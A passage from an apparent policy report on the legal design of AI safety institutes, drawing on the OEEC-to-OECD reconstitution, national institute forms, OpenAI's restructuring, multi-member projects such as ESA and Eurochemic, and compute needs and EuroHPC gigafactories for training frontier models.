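The Council could have ignored the Committee's work, and because it decided by mutual agreement, one government could have blocked the renewal of a decision that the others valued. To prevent this, all 20 governments signed a memorandum promising that their representatives would vote as the Committee recommended. The United States and Canada could each opt out of a recommendation by giving notice within ten days of depositing their ratification, and any other government could then ask the Committee to reconsider. Neither country opted out.

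| Part of the OEEC | What happened in 1961 |
| --- | --- |
| Property, treaties and contracts | Continued in the OECD |
| European Monetary Agreement, which had replaced the payments union | Continued |
| European Nuclear Energy Agency | Continued |
| Rules freeing payments for services and movements of capital | Continued |
| Work on training scientists and engineers | Continued under new committees |
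| Trade part of the liberalisation code | Ended; a Trade Committee took over discussion |
| European Productivity Agency | Ended; some of its work went back to national governments |
| Annual budget | Lapsed; the new Council voted its own |

The OEEC's productivity agency had started projects whose contracts required payments several years ahead. The OEEC had signed those contracts, so the OECD still owed the money after the agency closed. Because the decision approving the old budget had lapsed, the new Council had to vote the funds before the OECD could pay.

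### How the members gave up the trade code

The loss of the trade code mattered most to the smaller countries, which saw the code as their best protection against large neighbours restricting imports without warning. Belgium, Switzerland and Sweden wanted the OECD to keep most of the OEEC's powers over trade, while the United States and France wanted it to start without any.

The American government objected that freeing trade within one region put outsiders, including American exporters, at a disadvantage. It preferred to settle such matters in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which covered many more countries. It also doubted that Congress would approve the code. Dillon told the other ministers that Congress had refused three times in ten years to endorse specific trade rules, because the Constitution gives it authority over foreign trade.

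In July 1960 the 20 governments agreed to abandon the code. In return, the governments that had valued it got a Trade Committee, which could act quickly if one member's measures harmed another. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development* (1961) called the loss of the code a "painful" concession for some members. The Senate committee also found that the OECD's charter had broader objectives than the OEEC's, but fewer and much less demanding obligations. It approved the treaty by 16 votes to none, after repeated assurances that membership would give the president no new powers.

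Some Europeans were reluctant to discuss their trade problems in a larger forum. In *Recommendation 244 (1960) Concerning the functions of the OECD* (1960), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asked that the new convention let European states deal with purely European matters among themselves, if necessary through agreements that only some members joined.

Reconstitution also changed what happened to the trade code if the members disagreed. Under the OEEC, a government that wanted to repeal the code needed every other member's agreement, but under the new convention the code would lapse unless the members agreed to keep it. The small countries could have refused to sign the new convention or the protocol, but they would then have been blocking a reform that most of their allies wanted, for the sake of one set of rules.

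### Using the same method for an AI institute

Suppose ten countries set up an AI safety institute whose charter forbids it to train frontier models and lets the members amend the ban only if they all agree. If all ten later want to build models, they can sign a new charter without the ban and keep the institute's legal personality, buildings, computers and staff contracts. Declaring the ban permanent in the original charter would not stop them, because the states that made a treaty can replace it if they all agree. Founders who fear that every member might change its mind can't rely on the charter alone.

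If only nine of the ten countries agree, reconstitution doesn't help them, because the tenth can insist on the existing charter. The nine could withdraw and found another institute, but they would have no automatic right to the first institute's property.

An institute's agreements with AI companies could be another obstacle. Hahn argues that the members of an organisation can't by themselves oblige outsiders to treat it as the same body after its work has changed radically. Outsiders have to consent, though they may do so by not objecting in time. The OEEC signed a cooperation agreement with the IAEA in 1960. In 1962 the IAEA's Board considered whether the agreement still applied to the OECD, and decided that no further confirmation was necessary. Hahn suggests this was partly because the OECD had kept the same nuclear functions.

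A company that had lent unreleased models to a testing institute would have a much better reason to object if the institute became a developer. It could reasonably argue that it had agreed to share its secrets with a tester, not a competitor. Founders who want to discourage development could include a term in every access agreement requiring the institute to return or delete the company's models and confidential documents if the institute's members authorise frontier training. The members could still adopt a new charter unanimously, but they would know that the institute would then lose much of the material it needs for testing.

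Reconstitution would also give members a chance to weaken the institute's existing work. Its rules on publishing test results, protecting researchers' independence or sharing findings equally among members might exist only as council decisions. A government that had always disliked one of these rules could refuse to accept the new charter unless the other members dropped that rule. The members could reduce this risk by providing that existing decisions continue unless the new council repeals them, the reverse of the OECD's rule. If they chose the OECD's rule instead, they should agree on which decisions to keep, and promise to vote for them, before anyone signs.

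Countries that join an organisation while it is being changed may have the most bargaining power. Masujima finds that once the Europeans had agreed that the United States had to join, they accepted as much change as the Americans thought necessary. The United States still made concessions, but it got rid of the trade code, which it had never joined. A testing institute that needed a new member's chips or money to train a model might face similar demands, perhaps for a say over which models it continued to test.

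The OECD's history is weaker evidence about whether governments would agree to pay for such a project. The OEEC cost about $4 million a year, and the United States expected to pay no more than a quarter of the OECD's budget. The OECD's members mainly undertook to consult one another, and they closed one of the OEEC's operational agencies. Training a frontier model would cost billions and add a much larger operational job than any the institute had done before. Parliaments that ratified the OECD's convention in under ten months would probably want longer to consider such a project.

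Reconstitution also keeps the existing members together. Some American officials had imagined an "economic NATO", but the OEEC included neutral countries such as Sweden, Switzerland and Austria. Masujima argues that by choosing to reorganise the OEEC, the governments ruled out making the new body an arm of the Western alliance. An AI institute could have a similar problem if seven members wanted to train models and three had joined only for the testing. The seven would have to persuade the other three to accept a new charter they did not want, and might do better to start a separate project instead.

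## Legal form and projects run by only some members

If seven of the institute's ten members wanted to train a frontier model without the other three, they could run the project inside the institute or alongside it. The institute's legal form affects how easily they can do this, who may change the institute's task, how much it can pay engineers, and who is liable for the debts if a project fails.

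The simplest legal form is a unit of a ministry, which has no legal existence apart from the government. A legislature can instead create a statutory agency by passing a law, or a government can found a company and hold its shares. The European Union can set up a joint undertaking, a separate body that runs a research programme with governments or companies as partners. Several states can also found a treaty organisation, such as CERN.

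| Form | Who may change its task | Hiring and pay | Assets and borrowing | Who is liable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit of a ministry | Ministers | Civil service rules, with some exceptions | The state owns everything; the unit can't borrow | The state |
| Statutory agency | The legislature | Whatever the statute allows | Depends on whether the statute gives it legal personality | The agency if it is a separate legal person, otherwise the state |
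| State-owned company | The shareholders | Its own contracts, though budget rules may limit pay | Owns assets and can usually borrow | The company, unless the state gives a guarantee |
| EU joint undertaking | EU governments, on a proposal from the Commission | EU staff rules, unless its regulation departs from them | Owns assets; borrows only if its regulation allows it | The undertaking; members usually risk only their contributions |
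| Treaty organisation | The member states | Its own staff rules, often with tax-free salaries | Owns assets; borrows if the charter allows it | The organisation, and usually not its members |

National laws differ, and founders can write exceptions into most of these forms, so the table gives only the usual position.

Liability would matter far more to an institute that ordered billions of dollars' worth of chips than to one that only rents offices and pays salaries. The International Tin Council, a treaty organisation that bought tin to keep the price up, ran out of money in October 1985, owing banks and brokers about £900 million. Its creditors sued the member governments. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the members did not have to pay the council's debts, and the governments later settled for £182.5 million, about a fifth of the total. A supplier that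 knows of this case will probably want a government guarantee before selling a data centre to a treaty organisation on credit.

### The British institute has no statute

Andy Burnham abolished the science ministry, DSIT, within days of becoming prime minister in July 2026, though the British institute's website still describes the institute as a DSIT directorate. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, places it more exactly in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

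No Act of Parliament created the institute or lists its functions. Its closest equivalent to a charter is the UK government's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The paper argues that governments should test AI models because developers' own safety research has no common standard and only governments have the secret knowledge needed to test for some national security risks. Ministers can depart from a policy paper whenever they like. According to a note on Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, they changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name on 14 February 2025. Neither the new name nor the new department required an Act.

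The institute's job is to advise. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that its role was to build up evidence about AI risks to inform government decisions (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute's letter of 29 November fits that role. In it, directors de Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for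 global action*, 2026).

When Burnham read parts of the letter to the parliamentary committee, he called the institute a "global asset". He also proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the labs, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The government would need new legislation to force companies to admit such experts, because the institute has no power to compel anyone.

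Training a model doesn't require powers to compel anyone, so ministers could order it without a new Act if Parliament approved the money. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want a much smaller change, in which the institute would help British firms that test and certify AI systems. They similarly say this would go beyond its present remit and need "a conscious political decision". So the British institute has the most permissive legal form of any described here, and its budget is the main obstacle to building models.

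Ministers can disrupt the institute's work as easily as expand it. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, quotes a consultant who no longer expected to get anything done with the government before September or October while officials changed departments. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its July request to meet the institute was still unconfirmed after almost two months. The institute also now shares a department with the officials responsible for spreading AI through the civil service, who have some reason to prefer reassuring test results.

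### The American bill

The American centre is also an office that the executive branch set up inside an existing agency, but a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would establish it in statute. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call reports that the bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The administration has since renamed the centre again, which would be harder if a statute fixed its name.

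An authorisation only sets out what Congress may spend, and a separate law has to provide the money each year. Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Even $100 million a year would come to only $600 million over six years, which is too little to train a frontier model.

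The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre can hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap and withdrew that amendment too. A staffing cap could prevent development about as well as a narrow list of functions, since a training programme needs many engineers and the centre would need Congress's permission to hire them. But it is a poor way to keep an institute out of model building, because it would also limit testing.

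After the committee vote, the bill still needed the approval of the full House and the Senate. Obernolte is also working with Representative Lori Trahan on a larger draft that would combine the centre's statute with rules for frontier models and limits on state AI laws. The larger draft could get the centre into law faster or tie it to a much more controversial argument. Any bill that has not become law lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors then have to start again.

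A statute would better protect the centre from a president who wanted to close it. It would also make model development harder to start quietly, because an American agency needs Congress to authorise its activities and spending. But the centre would still be part of NIST and have no legal personality of its own, so it could not own a data centre or borrow money for one.

### Germany's possible company

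Until Germany chooses a permanent form for its institute, the federal cybersecurity office covers security and the network regulator covers safety. Pralle and colleagues write that the National Security Council's decision seemed to concern mainly cybersecurity, but the digital ministry has since promised a second phase with more topics and more capacity. The institute is also supposed to study the opportunities AI offers. Its task has therefore grown within months of the founding decision, and it still has no charter to amend.

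Some interest groups want to keep the institute separate from the two regulators, because AI companies might share more with a body that can't punish them. Pralle and colleagues suggest a GmbH (a German limited company) owned by the federal government. They link this option to pay and flexibility, since a company can sign its own employment contracts and doesn't have to use civil service pay grades.

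A state-owned company may have less freedom over pay than its legal form suggests. SPRIND, the federal innovation agency, has been a GmbH since 2019, but bodies that depend on federal grants generally may not pay their staff more than comparable government employees earn. Parliament had to pass a special law in 2023 to loosen this and other restrictions on SPRIND.

A GmbH's articles of association must state what the company does, and changing them takes three-quarters of the votes cast. If the federal government held all the shares, it could turn a testing company into a developer with one notarized shareholder resolution. A second shareholder with more than a quarter of the votes could block the change. To make the mandate harder to change, Germany could give such a stake to its regional governments, or parliament could fix the company's task in a statute.

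Several states can also jointly own a company. European XFEL, which runs an X-ray laser near Hamburg, has been a GmbH (a German limited liability company) since 2009, with shareholders from a dozen countries, under a treaty between their governments. A joint AI safety institute could do the same, with a treaty that states what it may never do and a company that hires staff, buys equipment and signs contracts.

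### The case for an EU joint undertaking

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a European laboratory that would build advanced AI from the start. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The laboratory's founding members would include EU countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

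Petropoulos and colleagues first decided that the laboratory would have to pay competitive salaries, take money from governments and companies, sell products as well as do research, share the benefits fairly, stay under public control, admit non-EU countries as full members and start soon after it was formally proposed. They then had an outside organisation, The Good Lobby, compare six existing institutional models, including CERN, the European Research Council and a Belgian non-profit. It found that a joint undertaking under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU fit best.

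Petropoulos and colleagues argue against a treaty organisation mainly because it would take too long to set up. Negotiating and ratifying a treaty takes years, whereas EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. Joint undertakings can also accept private money, and can distribute profits if the governing board agrees. Petropoulos and colleagues concede that choosing a joint undertaking wouldn't by itself solve the problem of pay. EuroHPC adopted the EU's ordinary staff rules and struggled to hire specialists, so they want the new body's regulation to depart from those rules.

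This legal form would make it fairly easy to change the laboratory's task. EU governments can adopt or amend the founding regulation by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. In 2024 they gave EuroHPC a new task in AI about five months after the Commission proposed it. A testing body with this form could therefore become a developer even if several members objected, and much sooner than CERN could amend its convention.

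Two features of Article 187 make it less suitable for a joint institute with members around the world. First, non-EU countries can sit on a joint undertaking's governing board, but they have no vote when EU governments change its regulation. Petropoulos and colleagues want major changes to require large majorities of both the full members and the founders. The regulation could require this for the board's decisions, but it could not stop EU governments from later amending the regulation. Second, Article 187 covers EU programmes of "research, technological development and demonstration". That wording plausibly includes training a frontier model, but a body that spent most of its effort serving paying customers would fit it less well. Petropoulos and colleagues partly avoid this problem by proposing that the laboratory license its closed models to trusted companies, which would serve the users.

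### How OpenAI's form followed its costs

OpenAI's history shows how rising costs can affect a research body's legal form. It began in December 2015 as an American non-profit that planned to do AI research without having to earn a return for investors. It was always free to build AI, so its case does not involve a move from testing into development. Within a few years, its leaders decided they needed billions of dollars for compute, but the non-profit had raised only around $130 million in donations.

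In 2019 OpenAI created a company under the non-profit's control and let investors buy into it. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and more than $10 billion later. The non-profit's board kept the legal power to run the company but had trouble using it. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

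In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose, and to end the non-profit's control. Investors had pressured OpenAI, and part of a later investment by the Japanese group SoftBank depended on a restructuring by the end of 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they supervise charities in those states. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control.

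The recapitalisation took effect on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The attorneys general agreed not to object on several conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
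- A safety committee of the foundation can require changes to a model or stop its release.
- The chair of that committee can't sit on the company's board, though he may observe its meetings.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of major changes in governance.

These conditions are useful to anyone designing an institute that might build models, because they let someone who doesn't run the company stop a release. They are weaker evidence that a founding purpose lasts. OpenAI's stated aim of benefiting humanity changed little between 2015 and 2025, while its owners, investors and incentives changed almost completely. The original non-profit also kept its control only after attorneys general with legal authority over it intervened. A treaty organisation has no such official, so its founders would have to give some outside body a right to object.

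### Four projects that some members ran

OpenAI changed its form because it needed outside money. States can instead raise money for a project from those willing to pay and leave the others out. The table compares four cases. The Ariane rocket began as one of ESA's first optional programmes. The OEEC's nuclear agency sponsored the Dragon reactor and the Eurochemic plant. The International Energy Agency (IEA, not the atomic energy agency) is a separate agency inside the OECD.

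| Project | Members | Money | Control | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ariane, agreed 1973 | France, Germany and several smaller contributors | France paid more than 60% | ESA, with the French space agency managing the work | First flight in 1979; a leading commercial launcher by the 1990s |
| Dragon, 1959–76 | Britain, the six countries of the European Economic Community, Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland | About £14 million for the first five years, mostly from Britain and the Six | A board of the participants; Britain's atomic energy authority held the site | The reactor worked; the project ended when Britain stopped paying |
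| Eurochemic, founded 1957 | Twelve countries, then thirteen | $20 million in initial share capital, later much more | Shareholders, with governments approving major decisions | Processed fuel from 1966 to 1974; liquidation took until 1990 |
| International Energy Agency, 1974 | Sixteen of the OECD's 24 members | A shared office budget; each country pays for its own oil stocks | A board with votes weighted partly by oil use | Still running, with more than 30 members |

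European governments failed to build a rocket together in the 1960s, and by 1973 they disagreed about what to do next. France wanted to try again with the rocket that became Ariane, Germany wanted to build a laboratory for the American space shuttle, and Britain wanted a communications satellite for ships. They agreed to do all three, with each country paying most for the project it liked best.

ESA's 1975 convention turned this bargain into a general rule. All members must pay for the agency's basic activities and its science programme, in proportion to their national income. Other programmes are optional. A majority of all the members can accept one, and any member can then stay out by formally declaring that it isn't interested. The participants agree on a budget and a scale of contributions, and they vote on how to run the programme. ESA owns the resulting equipment on their behalf.

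The convention also lets participants leave an optional programme if its cost rises more than 20% above the agreed budget. Suppose five countries agree to spend €5 billion on a frontier model, and the estimate then rises by 30%, to €6.5 billion. A country with a 30% share could pay its original €1.5 billion and leave. The other four would then have to pay €5 billion, about 10% more than the €4.55 billion they would have owed if it had stayed. An AI programme would need this kind of rule, because nobody can confidently predict the cost of a training run several years ahead.

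An optional programme still has to fit the organisation's purposes, which is why ESA's members had to reinterpret "peaceful" before starting their security programme. If an AI institute's charter bars the institute from training a frontier model, seven members can't avoid the ban by calling the training an optional programme, because the institute would still be doing the training.

### Dragon and Eurochemic

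The OEEC's nuclear agency was less involved in its projects. It brought interested countries together and helped them negotiate, but each project had its own agreement, budget and board. The two largest projects had very different legal forms and different outcomes.

Dragon was a project to build and run an experimental gas-cooled reactor at Winfrith, in southern England. It had no legal personality, so the British atomic energy authority signed contracts and held property for the other participants. This let the project start quickly, and the reactor first ran in August 1964, a little over five years after the agreement. The participants shared the research results and extended the agreement several times.

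The arrangement also left the project dependent on its host. By the mid-1970s Britain had chosen a different type of reactor for its power stations and no longer wanted to pay its share. The other participants could not agree to cover it, and Dragon closed in 1976, though the reactor was working well. A group that trained a model in one member's data centre would run the same risk, and the host would keep the weights unless the agreement provided otherwise.

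Eurochemic was a company owned by governments, public agencies and private firms. It had its own treaty and legal personality, and it built a plant at Mol, in Belgium, that separated usable uranium and plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Britain stayed out because it already had a plant. The shareholders learned the chemistry, which was one of the company's main purposes, and the larger ones then planned their own plants.

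By the time the plant opened in 1966, its owners were already starting to compete with it. It had too little business to cover its costs, and the shareholders repeatedly had to provide more money. They stopped processing fuel at the end of 1974 but took much longer to agree with Belgium on who would take over the site and pay for the radioactive waste. The same could easily happen to shared AI development. If members can take the training methods home, the richest ones may leave to build their own national models as soon as they have learned enough.

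Eurochemic's separate legal form protected the parent organisation. The company and the governments behind it had to deal with its debts and waste, and the nuclear agency didn't have to pay for them out of its own budget.

### How the International Energy Agency began inside the OECD

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut production and stopped shipments to the United States and some of its allies. The American government wanted the main oil-importing countries to prepare together for the next shortage. France thought this would provoke the producers and refused to join.

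France could have vetoed a new agency in the OECD's Council, but a rule kept from the OEEC also let members abstain and not be bound. On 15 November 1974 the Council created the International Energy Agency, with France, Finland and Greece abstaining. The obligations were in a separate treaty, which sixteen countries signed three days later. It required them to hold emergency oil stocks, at first enough to replace 60 days of imports, and to share oil in a serious shortage.

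The Council's decision placed the agency within the OECD, set out its staff arrangements and let it use the OECD's legal personality, while the treaty bound only the countries that chose to join it. Those countries began applying the treaty provisionally at once, before their parliaments had ratified it. The agency coordinated its first release of emergency stocks during the Gulf War in 1991, and France joined the following year.

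The sixteen got their agency in about a year because the OECD already existed and the reluctant members were willing to stand aside. An AI institute's charter could let some members start a project in the same way, by allowing the others to abstain without blocking the decision. But its founders should not assume that opponents would abstain as France did. France could ignore an oil-sharing scheme it disliked, but a government that thinks frontier training endangers everyone wouldn't feel much safer if it abstained.

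### Whether the parent can still do safety work

These projects did the parent organisations little harm. The OEEC's nuclear agency outlived Dragon and Eurochemic and still works on nuclear safety as part of the OECD. ESA's science programme has a guaranteed income because members can't move their compulsory contributions to a rocket project they prefer. But none of these parents worked mainly on testing products from its own project's competitors, so we can learn little from them about the main worry with AI.

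With an ESA-style optional programme, the institute itself would own a frontier model on behalf of some members, and the same director might oversee both the testers and the builders. Companies might stop lending their unreleased models to a competitor. Members that had joined only for the testing would then lose some of the testing they were paying for, even though they had contributed nothing to the new project.

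A separate company with its own treaty, like Eurochemic, would reduce this problem. The charter could forbid the institute from passing developers' confidential information to the company, and bar staff from moving between the two without a waiting period. The waiting period would also slow the loss of testers. A well-funded project nearby that paid more could hire 30 of the British institute's 100 or so technical staff in a few months.

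The institute could then test the project's models on the same terms as anyone else's. OEEC governments set a precedent for this in nuclear energy. On the day they signed Eurochemic's treaty, they also signed a convention on security control that let inspectors check that joint undertakings were not serving military purposes. The institute would need the right to see the project's models before release and, ideally, the power to stop a release, as OpenAI's safety committee has. Members that stayed out of the project should have votes on how the institute used that power, since they would have less money at stake.

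Even with these rules, the governments paying for the model would also provide most of the institute's budget. They might not have to interfere openly, because a director who depends on them for next year's money knows which test results they would welcome. It would help to require the institute to publish its tests of the project's models, and to let another country's institute repeat the tests.

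Putting the builders in a separate organisation doesn't suit members who want a model so that safety researchers can follow its training from the inside, because it recreates part of the access problem they were trying to solve. The treaty would have to give the institute's researchers a right to observe the training and request experiments, and the companies would then want to know what those researchers could take from one organisation to the other.

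Founders who want to keep an institute out of development should also ban it from sponsoring, staffing or housing a separate company that builds models. Even that could not stop seven governments from founding an independent laboratory, unless each member also promised not to take part in one. That is far more than most governments would promise in order to join a testing institute.

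## Who owns the computers and controls the models

A charter can permit an institute to train frontier models without providing the computers it would need. An AI institute with a broad mandate and a few hundred chips would be in much the same position as the IAEA, which had the legal power to hold nuclear fuel more than sixty years before its fuel bank received any uranium.

Computers are also the easiest ingredient of AI to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that people can easily share data, algorithms and trained models, whereas the owner of a chip can decide who uses it and measure how much they use it. A rule about hardware may therefore restrain an institute more reliably than a statement of its purposes, which lawyers can argue about.

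### How much compute a frontier model takes

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose an institute has 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

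10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, took about 3.4 × 10^25 operations to train. The institute could therefore match the scale of a leading model from early 2025, and probably do somewhat better with newer methods.

That is far below the frontier in December 2026. The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace had continued after Grok 4, the largest runs would now be near 5 × 10^27. Informal estimates for the biggest models of 2026 are lower, a little above 10^27.

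Public institutes have much less computing power. Britain's Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol operates, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of about the speed in the example, according to the UK government. Researchers can apply for up to 1.4 million chip-hours on it (UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*), enough to run about 160 chips for a year. The British safety institute has priority access to public computing, but even all of Isambard-AI would need more than seven years to match Grok 4's training run.

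| Compute | Operations |
| --- | --- |
| Largest award open to applicants on Isambard-AI | 2 × 10^24 |
| All of Isambard-AI for 90 days | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| The example: 10,000 chips for 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Europe's most powerful AI factory, about 25,000 chips, for 90 days | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 |
| Largest models of 2026 | Probably above 10^27 |

The example run would use 21.6 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, roughly what an H100 cost to rent in 2025, it would cost $43 million to $65 million, less than the British institute's budget for one year. A run of Grok 4's size would cost $700 million to $1 billion at the same prices, not counting staff, failed attempts and the many smaller experiments that come first. So a rich institute could afford to train a model about two years behind the frontier, but not a frontier model.

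*Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, a proposal by Reddel and Pataki from the Centre for Future Generations, estimates that a European laboratory would need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with leading companies by 2026. Each is about five times as fast as the chips in the example, so 90 days of training would take about 3 × 10^27 operations, a hundred times as many as in the example.

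### Four ways to get compute

An institute can own a cluster (linked chips that work as one machine), rent computing capacity from a cloud company, get time on a national supercomputer, or use models that AI companies lend it.

| Arrangement | Who can cut it off | Who decides what runs on it | How fast it can grow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own cluster | The host country; a chip supplier's government can stop upgrades | The institute | Usually a year or more for a large expansion |
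| Leased cloud capacity | The cloud company or its government | The institute, within the company's terms | Days for hundreds of chips, months for tens of thousands |
| Time on a national machine | The government that funds it | Whoever awards the time | Quickly up to the machine's size, then only when the government buys more |
| Access lent by AI companies | The company or its government | The company | At once for testing, but usually with no right to train |

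An institute has the most control over its existing chips if it owns them. Nobody abroad can easily switch them off, though the host country could cut the power or restrict their use by law. But frontier chips go out of date within a few years, so the institute has to keep asking its members for money and its suppliers for replacements.

Leasing suits an institute that wants to train one model and then go back to testing, because it doesn't have to keep the chips afterwards. But the cloud company sets the terms of use and can enforce them, even against a government. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit had used them to store mass surveillance data on Palestinians. A charter meant to rule out development would also need to cover leased chips, because a limit only on how many chips the institute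 may own would let it rent 100,000 for three months.

Using a national machine costs the institute little, but the institute has to compete with other users for time. The example run would take about 45% of a year's capacity on Isambard-AI, so ministers would have to make many scientists wait. The machine's main open call favours fields such as materials science, fusion and medicine. Expansion also depends on the government's timetable. The UK government (2025) committed £1 billion to increasing public computing capacity twentyfold in five years. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch estimates, the computing used in frontier training runs would grow twentyfold in less than two years.

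Working with companies' models is the least expensive option for an institute and lets it study the systems the public will actually use. But it does little to help the institute become a developer, because the company normally keeps the weights and decides which experiments to allow.

### How EuroHPC's mandate grew

EuroHPC, which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, is the clearest recent case of a research-computing body moving towards AI development. The EU created it in 2018 to pool money for supercomputers. In September 2023 the European Commission announced that it would open these machines to AI start-ups that wanted to train models. None of the six objectives in EuroHPC's founding regulation covered giving start-ups this access.

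The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative* (2024) gave the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking a seventh objective, "to develop and operate the AI factories". An AI factory is a supercomputer suited to training large AI models, with a data centre and staff who help people use it. According to the amendment, support for training on this scale was "not feasible under the current Regulation". The amendment took effect on 9 July 2024 (EuroHPC JU (2024)).

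In April 2025 the Commission proposed much larger sites called gigafactories. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) added them to EuroHPC's mandate the following January. The Council's stated reasons were that the next frontier models would need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factories had, and that the existing rules could not support such sites. A gigafactory has to handle the whole life of "very large AI models", including running them for large numbers of users.

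| | AI factories | AI gigafactories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 9 July 2024 | 20 January 2026 |
| EuroHPC's task | Develop and operate them | Support their establishment and access to them |
| EU money | Up to 50% of purchase and running costs | Up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment |
| Other money | Mostly the host countries | Countries at least match the EU; companies and their partners pay the rest |
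| Owner of the machines | EuroHPC | EuroHPC owns the part it paid for, or only buys time |
| EU's share of machine time | In proportion to its payment, up to 50% | In proportion to its payment |
| After at least five years | EuroHPC can transfer, sell or scrap the machine | EuroHPC's part can pass to the operators, who owe the EU machine time for its remaining value |

EuroHPC opened bidding for the AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. Industry will lead up to seven sites, and EuroHPC and national governments will buy computing time from them, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four sites must have at least 75,000 advanced chips and three at least 100,000. The plan calls for up to €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private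 money, but Open Future notes that the EU had firmly committed only about €1 billion. Most of the public money depends on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028.

In November EuroHPC postponed the deadline for the medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their national budget procedures, but kept the deadline for the large sites at 3 December 2026 (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). The sites have up to 18 months after the contracts to start work, so even the first will probably not run before the second half of 2028. Changing the regulation took about nine months from the Commission's plan, while the machines will take more than three years.

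At the speed in the example, a whole 75,000-chip site could do 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, less than half of Grok 4's total. Newer chips would do more. If the EU paid for 17% of the equipment, its share would equal 12,750 chips, or 4 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

But 17% of five years is equivalent to about 310 days' use of the entire site. If the contract let the EU save its time and use it all in one block, the EU could do 8 × 10^26 operations, more than it took to train Grok 4. An institute that bought time on such a site would need to negotiate the schedule as carefully as the percentage.

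EuroHPC provides the machines on which start-ups, companies and researchers train models, but it has not become a developer itself. The 2026 regulation allows it to give free computing time to European projects that build open frontier models, and it would choose those projects by competition. It has less control over the larger machines than the smaller ones, because the public share of the cost fell as the total rose. An institute that needed companies' money to reach the frontier would probably also have to give up some control.

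ESA's members moved into defence by reinterpreting their convention, whereas EU governments amended EuroHPC's regulation twice. They can do this by qualified majority, so they had little reason to stretch the old text. An easy amendment procedure may lead governments to change a mandate more often, but also to do so more honestly.

A safety institute could get gigafactory time without owning any chips. The EuroHPC JU says each paying country will manage and allocate its own share. Germany is among the 18 countries that signed the purchasing agreement, so it could give some of its time to its new institute, which could be enough for the example run.

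### The September 2026 access dispute

In September 2026 the British institute lost access to new American models, although it had not offended the companies that made them. Anthropic had already restricted one model, Mythos 5.1, to some American organisations. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

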